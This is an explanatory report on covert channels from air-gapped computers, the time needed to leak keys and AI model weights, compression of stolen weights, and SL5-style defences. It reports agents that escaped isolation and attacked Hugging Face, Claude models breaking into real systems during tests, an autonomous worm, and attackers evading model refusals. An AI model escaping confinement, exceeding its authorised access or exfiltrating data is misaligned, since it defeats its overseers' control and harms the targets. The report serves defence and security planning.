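The time a leak takes is the size of the data divided by the channel's rate:

time in seconds = size in bits / rate in bit/s

The table applies this to four rates from the experiments: 20 bit/s for near-ultrasound between laptops, 1,000 bit/s for the better radio signals from memory and power supplies, 100 kbit/s for BitJabber's memory signals, and 8.1 Mbit/s for the peak rate in *TrojPix* with a video cable.

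| Data | 20 bit/s | 1,000 bit/s | 100 kbit/s | 8.1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit encryption key | 13 seconds | 0.3 seconds | Under 0.01 seconds | Under 0.01 seconds |
| Page of 2,000 characters | 13 minutes | 16 seconds | 0.2 seconds | Under 0.01 seconds |
| 10 megabytes of documents | 46 days | 22 hours | 13 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 70-gigabyte AI model | 890 years | 18 years | 65 days | 19 hours |
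| 3.6-terabyte AI model | 46,000 years | 910 years | 9 years | 41 days |

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers it learned in training. A model with 70 billion of them takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte each. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 3.6 terabytes.

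These times are for malware that transmits without pauses or errors to a receiver that stays in range, so real leaks would take longer. Even so, a key or a password can leak through any of the channels, and a page of text through most of them. A collection of documents would take a long time to leak without a good radio channel. For a whole model, only the two fastest channels matter, because the model would be obsolete long before a slower one finished sending it.

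### Why the fastest channel matters for model weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND counted the size of the weights as an advantage for the defender. It assumed that the most advanced models take up terabytes, which makes theft "easier to monitor or prevent". RAND focused on weights because they are the product of the whole costly training process. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only computers to run the model and a description of its architecture, which is much smaller than the weights and easier to steal.

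Most covert channels are far too slow to leak a whole AI model, but the one in *TrojPix* is fast enough for smaller models. Even at the speed of its error-free file transfer, about 1.9 Mbit/s, a 70-gigabyte model would take a little over three days, so an attacker with a radio in the office next door could steal it over a long weekend.

This calculation applies to a workstation with a monitor, such as one a company uses to run a model trained on its own confidential records. It may not apply to the servers in an AI data centre, which normally run without a display, so *TrojPix* would have no picture to alter. Some have a video socket for maintenance, but an empty socket has no cable to act as an antenna. The receiver would also have to pick out one machine's signal in a hall full of similar equipment, which the experiment did not test.

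BitJabber is the more relevant precedent, since every server has memory. According to MIRI, its signal carried 100 kbit/s through 15 centimetres of concrete. But the tests used an older type of desktop memory, and the range fell from more than 8 metres with a glass-panelled computer case to about 3 metres with a metal one, which servers also have. At 100 kbit/s, an attacker would have to keep a receiver within a few metres of one server for 65 days to get a 70-gigabyte model.

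### What compression changes

Before sending the weights, a thief can compress them more than the owner would. Developers usually train models with 16 bits per parameter and often compress them to 8 or 4 bits to run them more cheaply. They rarely go much further, because the compressed model has to work immediately and at full speed. Brown and colleagues point out that a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training.

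Their method has three steps:

1. The thief divides the weights into small groups and finds a limited set of typical groups, called a codebook. Each real group is then replaced by the number of the codebook entry closest to it.
2. The thief compresses the remaining error in the same way, up to four times, and adds a scaling factor for each group.
3. After the theft, the thief rebuilds approximate weights from the codebook and trains the model briefly on ordinary text.

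Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter, then repaired it by training it on about 0.01% as much text as its original training used. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. Random weights given the same extra training scored 25.6%, about what guessing would score, so the knowledge came from the compressed weights.

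Going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about 14-fold compression, slightly less than the 16-fold reported in the paper. The paper's claim of no performance loss is also slightly too generous, because the model became worse at predicting ordinary text. Its log loss rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so it gave the correct next piece of text about a third less probability on average.

The evidence for larger compression factors is weaker. Brown and colleagues suggest that 160-fold compression, to 0.1 bits per parameter, may be possible for Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. They infer this from how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and did not run full evaluations of the model. They also argue that larger models are easier to compress, but their test of a model with 7 billion parameters doesn't support this. Its MMLU score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits per parameter. The comparison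 is inconclusive, though, because that model received only a twentieth as much repair training as the model it was compared with.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, compression would change the times as follows:

| Bits per parameter | Size | 1,000 bit/s | 100 kbit/s | 8.1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (as trained) | 140 GB | 35 years | 130 days | 38 hours |
| 8 (the 70-gigabyte model above) | 70 GB | 18 years | 65 days | 19 hours |
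| 1.15 (tested on a small model) | 10 GB | 2.6 years | 9 days | 2.8 hours |
| 0.1 (inferred, performance not tested) | 0.9 GB | 81 days | 19 hours | 14 minutes |

The 70-gigabyte model is already half its original size, so the tested method shrinks it only sevenfold. That still cuts a two-month transmission to nine days. Sound at 20 bit/s is still far too slow, taking about 130 years.

A shorter transmission is also less likely to attract attention. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the leak each day, the chance that it finishes unnoticed after T days is

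(1 − p)ᵀ

With a 5% chance of detection per day, a leak that takes 65 days would succeed about 4% of the time, and one that takes nine days about 63% of the time. The compression also adds some risk for the thief, because it uses computing power on the infected machine.

Brown and colleagues applied this formula to a theft over the internet, in which the attacker hides data in a chatbot's answers to 200,000 fake accounts. Under their assumptions for a service that produces text and images, stealing the GPT-4-sized model takes 118 days uncompressed and less than four days with 32-fold compression. The hidden data would average 2.8 Mbit/s, which is faster than *TrojPix*'s error-free file transfer, and the theft needs no radio near the building. Sound and radio are therefore unlikely to be a thief's first choice for a model with an internet connection, but they matter more once the owner has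 closed the network route.

The paper also tested ways to make stolen weights less useful. Extra training made the weights only 3 to 10% harder to compress. Constantly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together, failed because an attacker can largely undo the rearrangement. The most promising method was a watermark, a hidden 128-bit label in the weights that records where and when a copy existed, which can help trace a theft but not prevent it. The watermark takes a tenth of a second to add and survived further training, but nobody tried to remove it deliberately.

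### Limiting what can leave an AI data centre

If a model's weights are large and its answers are small, the owner can limit how much data leaves the building. RAND found "heated debate" about this among the experts it interviewed. Some considered the limit incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

Figures from Brown and colleagues help explain the disagreement. The researchers assume that a large public service sends ten pages of text a day to each of 100 million users. That is 24 trillion bits a day, and the model is 29 trillion bits. Any limit on outgoing data that lets such a service operate would therefore also let the whole model out in little more than a day. A limit is far more useful for a model that only a company's own researchers use.

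*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is mainly concerned with that second case. SL5 (Security Level 5) is the highest of five levels that RAND defined in 2024, and is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND's benchmark included a completely isolated network for stored weights and eight independent layers of security. RAND considered SL5 unachievable at the time. The new standard is a first draft from an industry task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

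Under the draft, the company's whole development network is air-gapped. The weights sit inside it in "weight enclaves", smaller isolated networks that run only approved and digitally signed programs. Hardware at the enclave's boundary caps the outgoing data rate, so malware cannot raise the limit by changing software. The cap is meant to hold even if nobody notices the attempted theft. To stay below it, the company can summarise results inside the enclave or remove a model's lengthy reasoning from its answers. Larger transfers must go on encrypted drives.

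Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a cap on output works only if the weights are much larger than the necessary output. They don't specify a limit, which would depend on the model's size and the expected attacker. The cap must be much lower if the weights can be compressed. To keep the 3.6-terabyte model from getting out within a year, it would have to be about 910 kbit/s for the original weights, 66 kbit/s at 1.15 bits per parameter and 5.7 kbit/s at 0.1 bits. For the 70-billion-parameter model at 1.15 bits, it would have to be 2.6 kbit/s. The same cap therefore protects small models less well than large ones, and an owner who calculates it from the uncompressed size will set it too high.

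Defenders need to limit the total amount of data sent, as well as the rate. According to an online summary of a conference talk by Ziyad Edher of Anthropic, *So you think you can airgap? (No.)* (2026), the company relies on the weights being terabytes in size while legitimate traffic is only megabytes per second. But a steady megabyte per second would carry out 3.6 terabytes of weights in 42 days, or in three days if they were compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter. The defender therefore has to track how much data leaves over a period of weeks and investigate why. Thiergart and colleagues include such accounting among their additional measures.

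These limits apply only to data that passes through the network, so they don't affect sound or radio. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that records a fingerprint of all traffic on a data centre's cables. The gateway also overwrites unused or arbitrary fields in each packet and changes the packets' timing, so that neither can carry a hidden message. The design explicitly leaves checking the building for secret communication devices to others.

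The SL5 draft addresses the physical channels with the kinds of measures governments use for secure rooms. It requires radio shielding, filtered power and soundproof walls, and bans microphones, cameras and wireless devices from the protected area. Racks with access to the most sensitive weights go into shielded enclosures, though how much these enclosures must weaken a signal is still an open question. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* also lists leaked emanations and access to air-gapped networks among the routes to model weights.

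RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a building that runs finished models but does not train new ones. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, connects them through one-way data diodes and uses mathematical proofs to check the most important components. RAND had called SL5 impossible two years earlier, but now believes such a facility can meet it with existing technology. This is partly because the design is so restrictive, with fixed software, limited connections and few people allowed inside. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and trials, not for general use.

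Diodes also cannot solve the problem alone. A model that answers questions needs at least one outgoing path, and its weights could leave the same way unless something limits how much data goes out. A diode also does not block radio signals from nearby computer memory.

### A design that tolerates a small leak

MIRI's design of May 2026 covers physical channels in more detail, but for a different problem. If countries agreed to restrict what AI chips may do, inspectors would have to verify compliance in data centres whose owners may be cheating. The inspectors can monitor the fibre-optic cables, but an owner could bypass the monitors by sending data through radio, sound, power cables or cooling water. The owner could also have hidden transmitters in the servers, which makes leaks harder to prevent than when malware runs on unmodified machines.

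The design accepts a leak of a few kilobits per second instead of trying to stop every bit. MIRI calculates that a 70-gigabyte model would take over three years to leak at 5 kbit/s. Such a slow link would also be of little use for secretly training a model across several sites.

The design puts a sheet-metal enclosure around every group of eight racks and more metal between the racks. Cables, air and water enter through passages with at least two right-angle bends. The cooling water falls through open air in a transparent tank, because an unbroken column of water could carry sound. Power filters remove fast electrical signals. Jammers inside the enclosure fill the radio bands with noise. Sensors can detect other signals during short, unpredictable pauses in the jamming, or by subtracting the noise, whose exact pattern the inspectors know. Inspectors also make unannounced visits and take some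 of the servers apart.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for each group of racks, or at most about half a percent of the racks' $32 million price. Guards and inspections would cost extra, and dismantling ten racks completely would destroy equipment worth tens of millions of dollars.

The measures are intended for existing data centres. This is compatible with the warning from Thiergart and colleagues that companies cannot retrofit SL5 at short notice, because a defender who tolerates a small leak can use much simpler construction.

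### Does the defender have the advantage?

MIRI argues that it does, because the cheating owner has to evade every layer of detection every time. The owner loses everything if the inspectors find a single violation, and the inspectors can keep adding sensors without revealing how sensitive those sensors are.

This reasoning doesn't apply to ordinary theft. A thief caught halfway may lose some equipment and try again, and a government may not care about being exposed. Once the weights are out, the owner cannot get them back. Unlike MIRI's inspectors, though, an owner who fears theft has full control of the building and its hardware.

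The mathematics behind the design also depends on where the receiver is. MIRI adapts the Shannon-Hartley formula to

C ≤ B × log₂(1 + P × a / J)

where B is the bandwidth, P the power of the covert signal, a the fraction of it that gets through the shielding, and J the power of the jamming. Suppose the jamming is 20 dB stronger than the signal and the metal weakens the signal by another 40 dB. Over a band 1 GHz wide, the limit is then about 1,400 bit/s, well within the allowance.

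The formula is correct if the receiver sits in its own jammed enclosure, as a second group of racks would. A thief's receiver would more likely be outside, where the jamming noise reaches it through the same metal as the signal. The metal weakens both equally, so their ratio stays at 20 dB and the limit is about 14 Mbit/s. Shielding helps against an outside receiver only once it has weakened the signal to the level of the natural background noise. No practical link would come close to 14 Mbit/s under these conditions, but the example shows that shielding and jamming don't always reinforce each other as much as the formula suggests.

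Power cables are another weak point. Each group of racks has 64 of them, and even good filters let low frequencies through. By MIRI's figures, the cables could together carry between 640 kbit/s and 4.3 Mbit/s in theory, far above the few kilobits allowed. The design relies on added noise to reduce this to tens of bits per second per cable, but together the cables would still use up much of the allowance.

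If the 5 kbit/s allowance applies to each group separately, a data centre with 100 groups could leak 500 kbit/s. Servers that run copies of the same model could each send a different part of it, and all 70 gigabytes would leak in 13 days. Compression would also shorten the time, because MIRI's figure of three years is for uncompressed weights. At 5 kbit/s, the same model would take about six months if compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, and 16 days at 0.1 bits.

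Inspections are useful mainly against widespread tampering. If a share p of the racks contains hidden hardware and inspectors examine n racks chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Inspecting ten racks gives an 89% chance of finding an affected one if a fifth of all racks are affected, but a chance below 10% if one in a hundred is. These figures assume that an inspection never misses anything. To reach 95% in the second case, inspectors would have to examine about 300 racks, which would cost over a billion dollars if they destroyed them all. MIRI is unsure whether inspectors or attackers have the advantage with the best-hidden hardware. Taking a server apart reveals nothing if the transmitter is an ordinary memory chip controlled by malware.

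The assessment rests on a three-week survey of published research, and nobody has tested a prototype. The survey aims to cover every physical channel, but its author calls BitJabber the fastest radio channel they know of from unmodified hardware, and *TrojPix* is far faster. The omission matters little for servers without screens, but it shows that such a list can easily be incomplete. MIRI expects countries would want to build the system and have experts attack it before trusting it. Until then, the claim that defenders have the advantage is an informed guess, though it is reasonable to believe that enclosures, filters and noise can make leaks much slower at moderate cost.

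### When a few bits are enough

Anyone who relies on limiting the leak rate assumes that a small leak does little harm. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) challenges this assumption in revisiting Lampson's advice to limit the rate of any leak one cannot stop.

An ordinary program doesn't select data by importance, so a small leak will probably reveal something unimportant. A sender that can reason, such as a capable AI system, can pick the most damaging fact. If the receiver knows which question matters, the sender only has to transmit the answer. It takes a single bit to reveal whether a person has a particular illness or will default on a loan, and halving the channel's capacity only doubles the time needed to send that bit.

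Schroeder de Witt argues that limiting a channel's capacity limits harm only if the sender doesn't choose strategically what to send, the two sides have no shared idea of which fact matters, or the remaining capacity is too small for even the most harmful fact. The argument is theoretical, and the receiver still has to be able to do harm with the information. But it fits air-gap leaks well, because some data can do far more damage per bit than others.

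A strict limit on the leak rate gives real protection to model weights but almost none to small secrets. The value of the weights is spread over billions of bits, and Brown and colleagues assume that an incomplete copy is worth far less than a whole one. At 5 kbit/s, a 256-bit key leaks in a twentieth of a second, and 54 megabytes, or 27,000 pages of text, can leak in a day. That would be ample for the design of a model or the methods used to train it. RAND notes that an engineer can also memorise a model's architecture and leave the building with it.

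Leaking a key can be enough to expose a whole model. The SL5 draft lets companies move weights between sites on encrypted drives, and a thief who copies such a drive needs only the key to read its 70 gigabytes of data. Near-ultrasound at 20 bit/s could send the key in 13 seconds, while sending the model would take 890 years.

Slowing the channel cannot prevent this, so the defender has to keep the key where malware can't read it. The draft therefore requires AI chips to store their keys in a separate secure component the rest of the server cannot access. Passwords and other keys that people or ordinary programs must handle can at least be set to expire quickly. An expired password is useless to a thief, but changing an encryption key doesn't protect a drive that somebody has already copied.

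## What does AI change for someone trying to get data out?

AI systems now help attackers find flaws, write malware and interpret noisy recordings. But nobody appears to have published a test in which an AI system built or operated a sound or radio channel across an air gap. The evidence comes from attacks on connected computers and from experiments with side channels, so conclusions about isolated computers are partly inference.

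### Getting in

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker.) The exploit bypassed two-factor login in a popular administration tool, but attackers still needed a valid password. Google bases its conclusion on the style of the code, which had textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score.

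An attacker could use AI in the same way to find flaws in the programs that isolated computers run. The exploit would still have to reach those computers on a USB drive, through a supplier or with an insider's help. AI tools may make the supplier route easier. The same report describes a group called TeamPCP that attacks AI software and the components it depends on, so an organisation that installs such software on an isolated network could itself bring in malware.

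Attackers also use AI to research their targets. In one case, someone tried to identify the exact make and model of an important person's computer and asked the AI for photos of that person using it. Google Threat Intelligence Group writes that such research often comes before a tailored exploit or a search for side channels. The same research would be useful for covert channels, because many depend on particular hardware. Guri's gyroscope channel, for example, needs a different tone for each phone model. Google does not report that anyone went on to use a physical channel.

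### Writing the software

The best evidence that AI reduces the work of writing malware is VoidLink, a set of programs for attacking Linux servers. According to Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), AI wrote almost all of it, probably under the direction of one person. The developer accidentally left planning documents and source code on an open server. The documents schedule more than 30 weeks of work for three teams, but a test file dated a week after the project began shows working software with more than 88,000 lines of code. When Check Point's researchers gave the plans to the programming tool the developer had used, it produced similar code.

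But VoidLink's developer was experienced and started from a small existing code base. Most of the AI use visible on criminal forums is much less sophisticated, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026). It adds that skilled attackers leave fewer traces there, so anyone judging from the forums probably underestimates what the best attackers do.

VoidLink communicates over ordinary networks, so it is not evidence about covert channels. Still, a capable model could probably write the signal-processing software for such a channel, since the methods are the same as in ordinary modems and any engineering student can look them up. That would let more people attempt such an attack, including people who know nothing about radio or acoustics.

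But writing the software is only part of the work. In the experiments, many of the problems came from particular machines and rooms. Carrara's receivers missed more than a third of the data blocks at one setting, and the motherboard speaker in *CASPER* played tones up to 300 Hz off pitch. Finding such faults takes measurement. An attacker who knows the target's computer model can buy the same one and test it, but can rarely test the room.

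### Working without instructions

Malware normally reports what it has found and waits for orders, so attackers would like a way to send commands to isolated machines. *Talking to the Airgap* (2025) says, "Once implanted, sophisticated malware is seldom fire-and-forget." An AI model running on the isolated machine might be able to make some of the attacker's decisions itself.

Most known AI-enabled malware cannot do this. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported that attackers had begun to use such malware in real operations. A later example, PROMPTSPY, infects Android phones, sends a description of the screen to Google's Gemini model over the internet, and gets back instructions on where to tap or swipe. On a computer without an internet connection, it would get no instructions.

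A research worm built by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, avoids this dependence. The worm, a self-spreading program, carries its own open-weight language model, one whose weights anyone can download. The model fits on a single graphics processor (GPU). When the worm takes over a computer with a suitable GPU, it installs a copy of the model there. Infected machines without a suitable GPU send their prompts to that copy over the local network.

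The researchers ran the worm 15 times for seven days each in a sealed virtual network of 33 machines. Nobody gave it instructions during the runs. On average it gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. (The paper describes the first figure as 73.8% of the network, but it is 70%. The higher percentage seems to be the share of the 31.3 vulnerabilities that the worm had identified.)

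This is strong evidence that malware can plan an attack without a link to its owner, but the conditions favoured the worm. The researchers had put known vulnerabilities on every machine. Three of these became public only after the model was trained, and the worm could exploit them because it could read public security advisories while it ran. On an isolated network, somebody would have to bring that information in. Guan and colleagues did not test a covert channel.

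A model is also large to smuggle in. One with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, and running it keeps a GPU busy. A computer that allows only approved programs would block it. But some isolated networks may already have a model. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) argues that organisations with sensitive data should run language models inside air-gapped systems instead of using cloud services. Malware on such a network could try to use the organisation's own model, so access to the model needs the same controls as access to the files the model can read.

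Even a very capable model on an air-gapped computer would lack information that exists only outside it, such as whether the receiver was in place or whether the last message had arrived.

### Choosing what to send

Slow channels are a problem for an attacker who wants documents, and choosing what to send could help more than a faster transmitter. Ten megabytes of text is about 5,000 pages, which would take 46 days to send over a near-ultrasonic link at 20 bit/s. If a model on the infected computer picked out the most useful page, sending only that page would take 13 minutes.

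A language model could also compress the text. In 1951 Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries only about one bit per letter, because readers can guess much of what comes next. Computers usually store each letter in eight bits. Language models are very good at guessing what comes next, so a sender and receiver with the same model can get fairly close to Shannon's figure. The chosen page would then take about two minutes to send. But a single wrong bit can garble everything after it, so the message needs better error correction.

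Neither method helps with passwords and encryption keys, because they are already short and a random key has no pattern to compress. AI therefore makes the biggest difference for documents, which the slow channels could hardly carry before.

Attackers have already used AI to sort stolen data. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to search stolen data and rank it by intelligence value. The victims' computers were connected to the internet. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work. That would be a serious weakness on a one-way link, because the person receiving a summary could not ask to see the original data.

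Schroeder de Witt argues that a tiny channel can do great harm if the sender chooses well what to send, and doubts that better AI will help defenders as much as senders. Defenders would mostly use it to monitor channels and reduce how much data they can carry, while a sender would use it to find the most damaging fact that still fits. No experiment has tested this argument. It also depends on the sender having access to something damaging, which the owner can limit by keeping unrelated secrets on separate machines.

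### Recovering weak signals

Machine learning has had its clearest success with side channels, such as the sound of typing. Each key makes a slightly different sound, so a neural network can learn to identify keystrokes from a recording. Noise causes mistakes, but a language model can correct many of them because people mostly type real words.

Ayati, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Making Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Noisy Keyboards Viable*, tested this on keystrokes recorded by a phone and over Zoom, with random noise added by computer. They measured the result with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a text matches the original. A small model that could run on modest hardware did almost as well as GPT-4o, which they estimated to be 67 times as large.

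Earlier attacks that identify keystrokes from their sound worked poorly on keyboards that were not in the training data. In the master's thesis *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards*, Maurya (2026) used recordings of 53 people typing on 37 laptop keyboards and trained a network to ignore the differences between keyboards. The network identified 81.3% of keystrokes on unfamiliar keyboards, compared with 48 to 58% for standard networks.

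In *Deep-TEMPEST*, Fernández, Martínez and colleagues (2024) trained a network to reconstruct a screen's picture from the radio waves its HDMI cable gives off. They trained it first on simulated signals, which took very little effort to produce, and then on real recordings.

| Signal | Measure | Without the added AI | With it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing with medium noise | BLEU score | 0.07 | 0.90 | Ayati and colleagues |
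| Typing on unfamiliar keyboards | Sentences recovered without an error | 42.6% | 72.8% | Maurya |
| HDMI cable | Characters read wrongly | 92% | 30% | Fernández and colleagues |

The thesis's figure of 42.6% of sentences recovered perfectly is hard to reconcile with its figure of 81.3% of keystrokes recovered correctly. If the errors fell at random, a 30-character sentence would come out perfectly only about once in 500 attempts. Either the errors were concentrated in a few sentences or the sentences were very short. The thesis is still good evidence that a language model improves the result, but weak evidence of how often an attacker would recover a normal sentence.

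The other two systems were also tested under limited conditions. One was tested with computer-generated noise, which is more regular than office noise. The HDMI network got about half the characters wrong in an example with a different screen resolution. On simulated pictures, its error rate rose to 49% with unfamiliar fonts, though a little extra training brought it back to 30%.

Fernández and colleagues also found two simple countermeasures. Adding noise to the picture, too faint for the user to notice, made most of the recovered text illegible, and a background that fades from light to dark made the reconstruction fail completely. They did not test whether an eavesdropper could overcome these measures by training a network on altered pictures.

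These results matter for air-gapped computers because side-channel attacks don't require malware. AI therefore makes it easier to steal data even from a computer that has been kept free of malware, although the eavesdropper gets only what somebody types or displays.

Language models are much less useful for random data. In Maurya's tests, they raised the recovery rate by 8 to 12 percentage points for typical human passwords, but by no more than 2 or 3 for random strings. A random password from a password manager therefore protects well against this kind of correction, and it is safer still if the user doesn't have to type it.

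Covert channels leave less room for improvement because the sender designs the signal to be easy to decode. When the signal uses separate tones, the noise is purely random, and the receiver doesn't know the exact phase of each tone, the standard method of comparing the energy at each pitch is already the best possible, so no neural network can beat it. Kozlenko (2025), in *Software Defined Demodulation of Multiple Frequency Shift Keying with Dense Neural Network*, trained a network to distinguish 64 tones in simulated noise and reports that it came within 2 dB of the theoretical limit. The true gap is probably larger, because the formula used for the limit applies to two tones, and an ideal receiver for 64 tones needs about 5 dB less signal for each bit.

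Machine learning could help more with echoes and uneven hardware, which are harder to describe with a formula. But Tabak and colleagues reached 4,000 bit/s between laptops with an ordinary equaliser. AI may help attackers mainly by making such software easier to write, since most of the covert experiments did not use AI.

Defenders can train neural networks on signals too. In *AI-Enabled Covert Channel Detection in RF Receiver Architectures* (2026), Abdelazim, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues detected hidden data in the transmissions of tampered wireless chips with about 90% accuracy.

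### Devices that always listen

The spread of AI pendants, pins, glasses and meeting recorders gives attackers more possible receivers. Many of these devices send their recordings to a server, so an attacker might only have to break into the owner's account, without infecting the device. This is an inference from how the devices work. Nobody appears to have published a test with one, and the closest experiment is Guri's with a smartwatch.

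The recordings may not contain the signal, though. Speech recognition software commonly uses audio sampled 16,000 times per second, which cannot represent sound above 8 kHz, so a near-ultrasonic signal at 18 kHz would be lost before the recording reached the server. The smartwatch attack avoided this problem because the attacker's program controlled the microphone. With an AI pendant, the attacker would need similar control or a lower pitch that people can hear.

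Typing is a more realistic target because much of its sound is in the range that speech devices record. Ayati and colleagues note that keystrokes often remain audible in video calls despite noise suppression. Maurya found that the compression used for internet calls makes keystrokes considerably harder to recognize, but that a specially trained neural network recovers much of the lost accuracy. An always-listening device on a desk is therefore more clearly a threat to what people type on an isolated computer than a way for malware to send files. Keeping such devices out of the room prevents them from being used for either purpose.

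### What AI does not change

AI cannot raise the Shannon limit of a channel or make a laptop's loudspeaker play sounds that its diaphragm cannot produce. Better decoding extends the range only modestly. A receiver that needs only half the signal power works about 40% further away if the signal spreads freely.

A receiver still has to be close enough to pick up the signal. AI can help an attacker choose a hiding place for it or persuade an employee to install an app, but it can't make a memory bus's radio signal detectable from another city. In most of the experiments with unmodified computers, the receiver was within a few metres.

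Covert channels still require malware on the isolated computer. Xiao, Feng and Han make this assumption in *Turning GPU into an FM Radio* and call it standard in the field. Controls on USB drives, software updates and suppliers that work against other malware should therefore also work against AI-written malware, although they may face more attempts.

### Could an AI system signal out by itself?

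So far, the AI has been an attacker's tool. A different worry is that an AI system on an isolated computer might find a way to communicate that its owners had not thought of.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002) describes an experiment that people often cite on this question. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary program, not a language model, to design an oscillator, a circuit whose voltage rises and falls regularly. The program varied the connections between transistors on a special board, kept the circuits that scored best and varied them further. Some of the successful circuits passed the test by picking up and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers instead of generating the oscillation themselves.

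The program had built a radio receiver although nobody had asked for one. This is good evidence that an automatic search can exploit physical effects its designers overlooked. But the circuit only received signals and did not send them. The search also needed a score that rewarded the result and hardware that software could rewire, and an ordinary computer doesn't let a program rearrange its transistors.

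*Talking to the Airgap* reports that some embedded devices, the small computers built into machines, can receive radio commands even though they have no radio. The researchers found suitable settings by trying many configurations of the devices' built-in parts and measuring how each responded to a test signal. An AI agent with the same access and a cooperating transmitter could probably run the same search, but nobody has reported one doing so.

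The hardware that runs AI models can also transmit data. Xiao and colleagues sent data through a GPU's magnetic field, which comes from the large currents in its power wires. Their program, which needed no administrator rights, changed the field's frequency by varying the mix of calculations and memory operations, and a sensor costing about $3 picked up the signal. With three consumer GPUs, they reached more than 133 bit/s with fewer than 1.2% of the bits wrong, over three times the rate that Zhang and colleagues list for *ODINI*. They also sent text through 25 centimetres of concrete and data out of a Faraday cage.

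A language model running on a GPU produces text, but other software decides when each calculation takes place, so the model does not control these currents. To signal deliberately, it would need permission to run its own programs on the computer, as AI agents often have, and somebody would need to have set up a receiver to pick up the message. An agent could learn from published papers how such a channel works, but it would have no reason to think anybody was listening.

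Two reports from 2026 bear on whether AI agents stay within the limits people set for them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations.

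These failures depended on software and misconfigured networks, not on sound or radio. Real air gaps would have kept the agents away from the outside systems. The incidents still weaken the assumption that an agent will avoid an available route because its owners did not intend it to be used. The owner of an isolated network should therefore treat an AI agent on it like any other program that might be hostile, and give it only the files and permissions its task requires.

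An AI system can also leak data unintentionally. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes how an eavesdropper who has already profiled a device's electromagnetic emissions could use them to recover the output of a model running on it. Because this is a side channel, restricting what the model may do would not prevent the leak, but shielding the device or keeping people away from it would help.

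### Safeguards in the models

AI companies train their models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, and they can close the accounts of people who misuse the models. These measures have some effect on malware that depends on a company's service. For example, Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTSPY. But Google Threat Intelligence Group found attackers who got help by posing as security experts, and others who bought access through services that hide who the customer is.

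Such controls do not apply to a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware or on a hijacked machine. Guan and colleagues therefore call refusals and usage limits "structurally irrelevant" to their worm. They would also be irrelevant to a model on an isolated computer, because its maker could not see the requests or switch the model off.

Another approach is to restrict who can use the most capable versions. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic announced two versions of the same model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This protection depends on keeping the weights secret, because anyone who stole them could run the model without Anthropic's checks.

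A company that publishes its model's weights has to build the protection into the model itself. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That doubled the share of tasks it failed, but its predecessor had scored only 33%. General progress in programming and reasoning evidently raised the score more than removing the material lowered it.

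Moonshot's method would probably have even less effect on the signalling part of an air-gap attack. Material about cyberattacks can be filtered out, but ordinary textbooks on modems, audio and radio explain how to turn bits into tones and back. A model without that knowledge would be much less useful to engineers.
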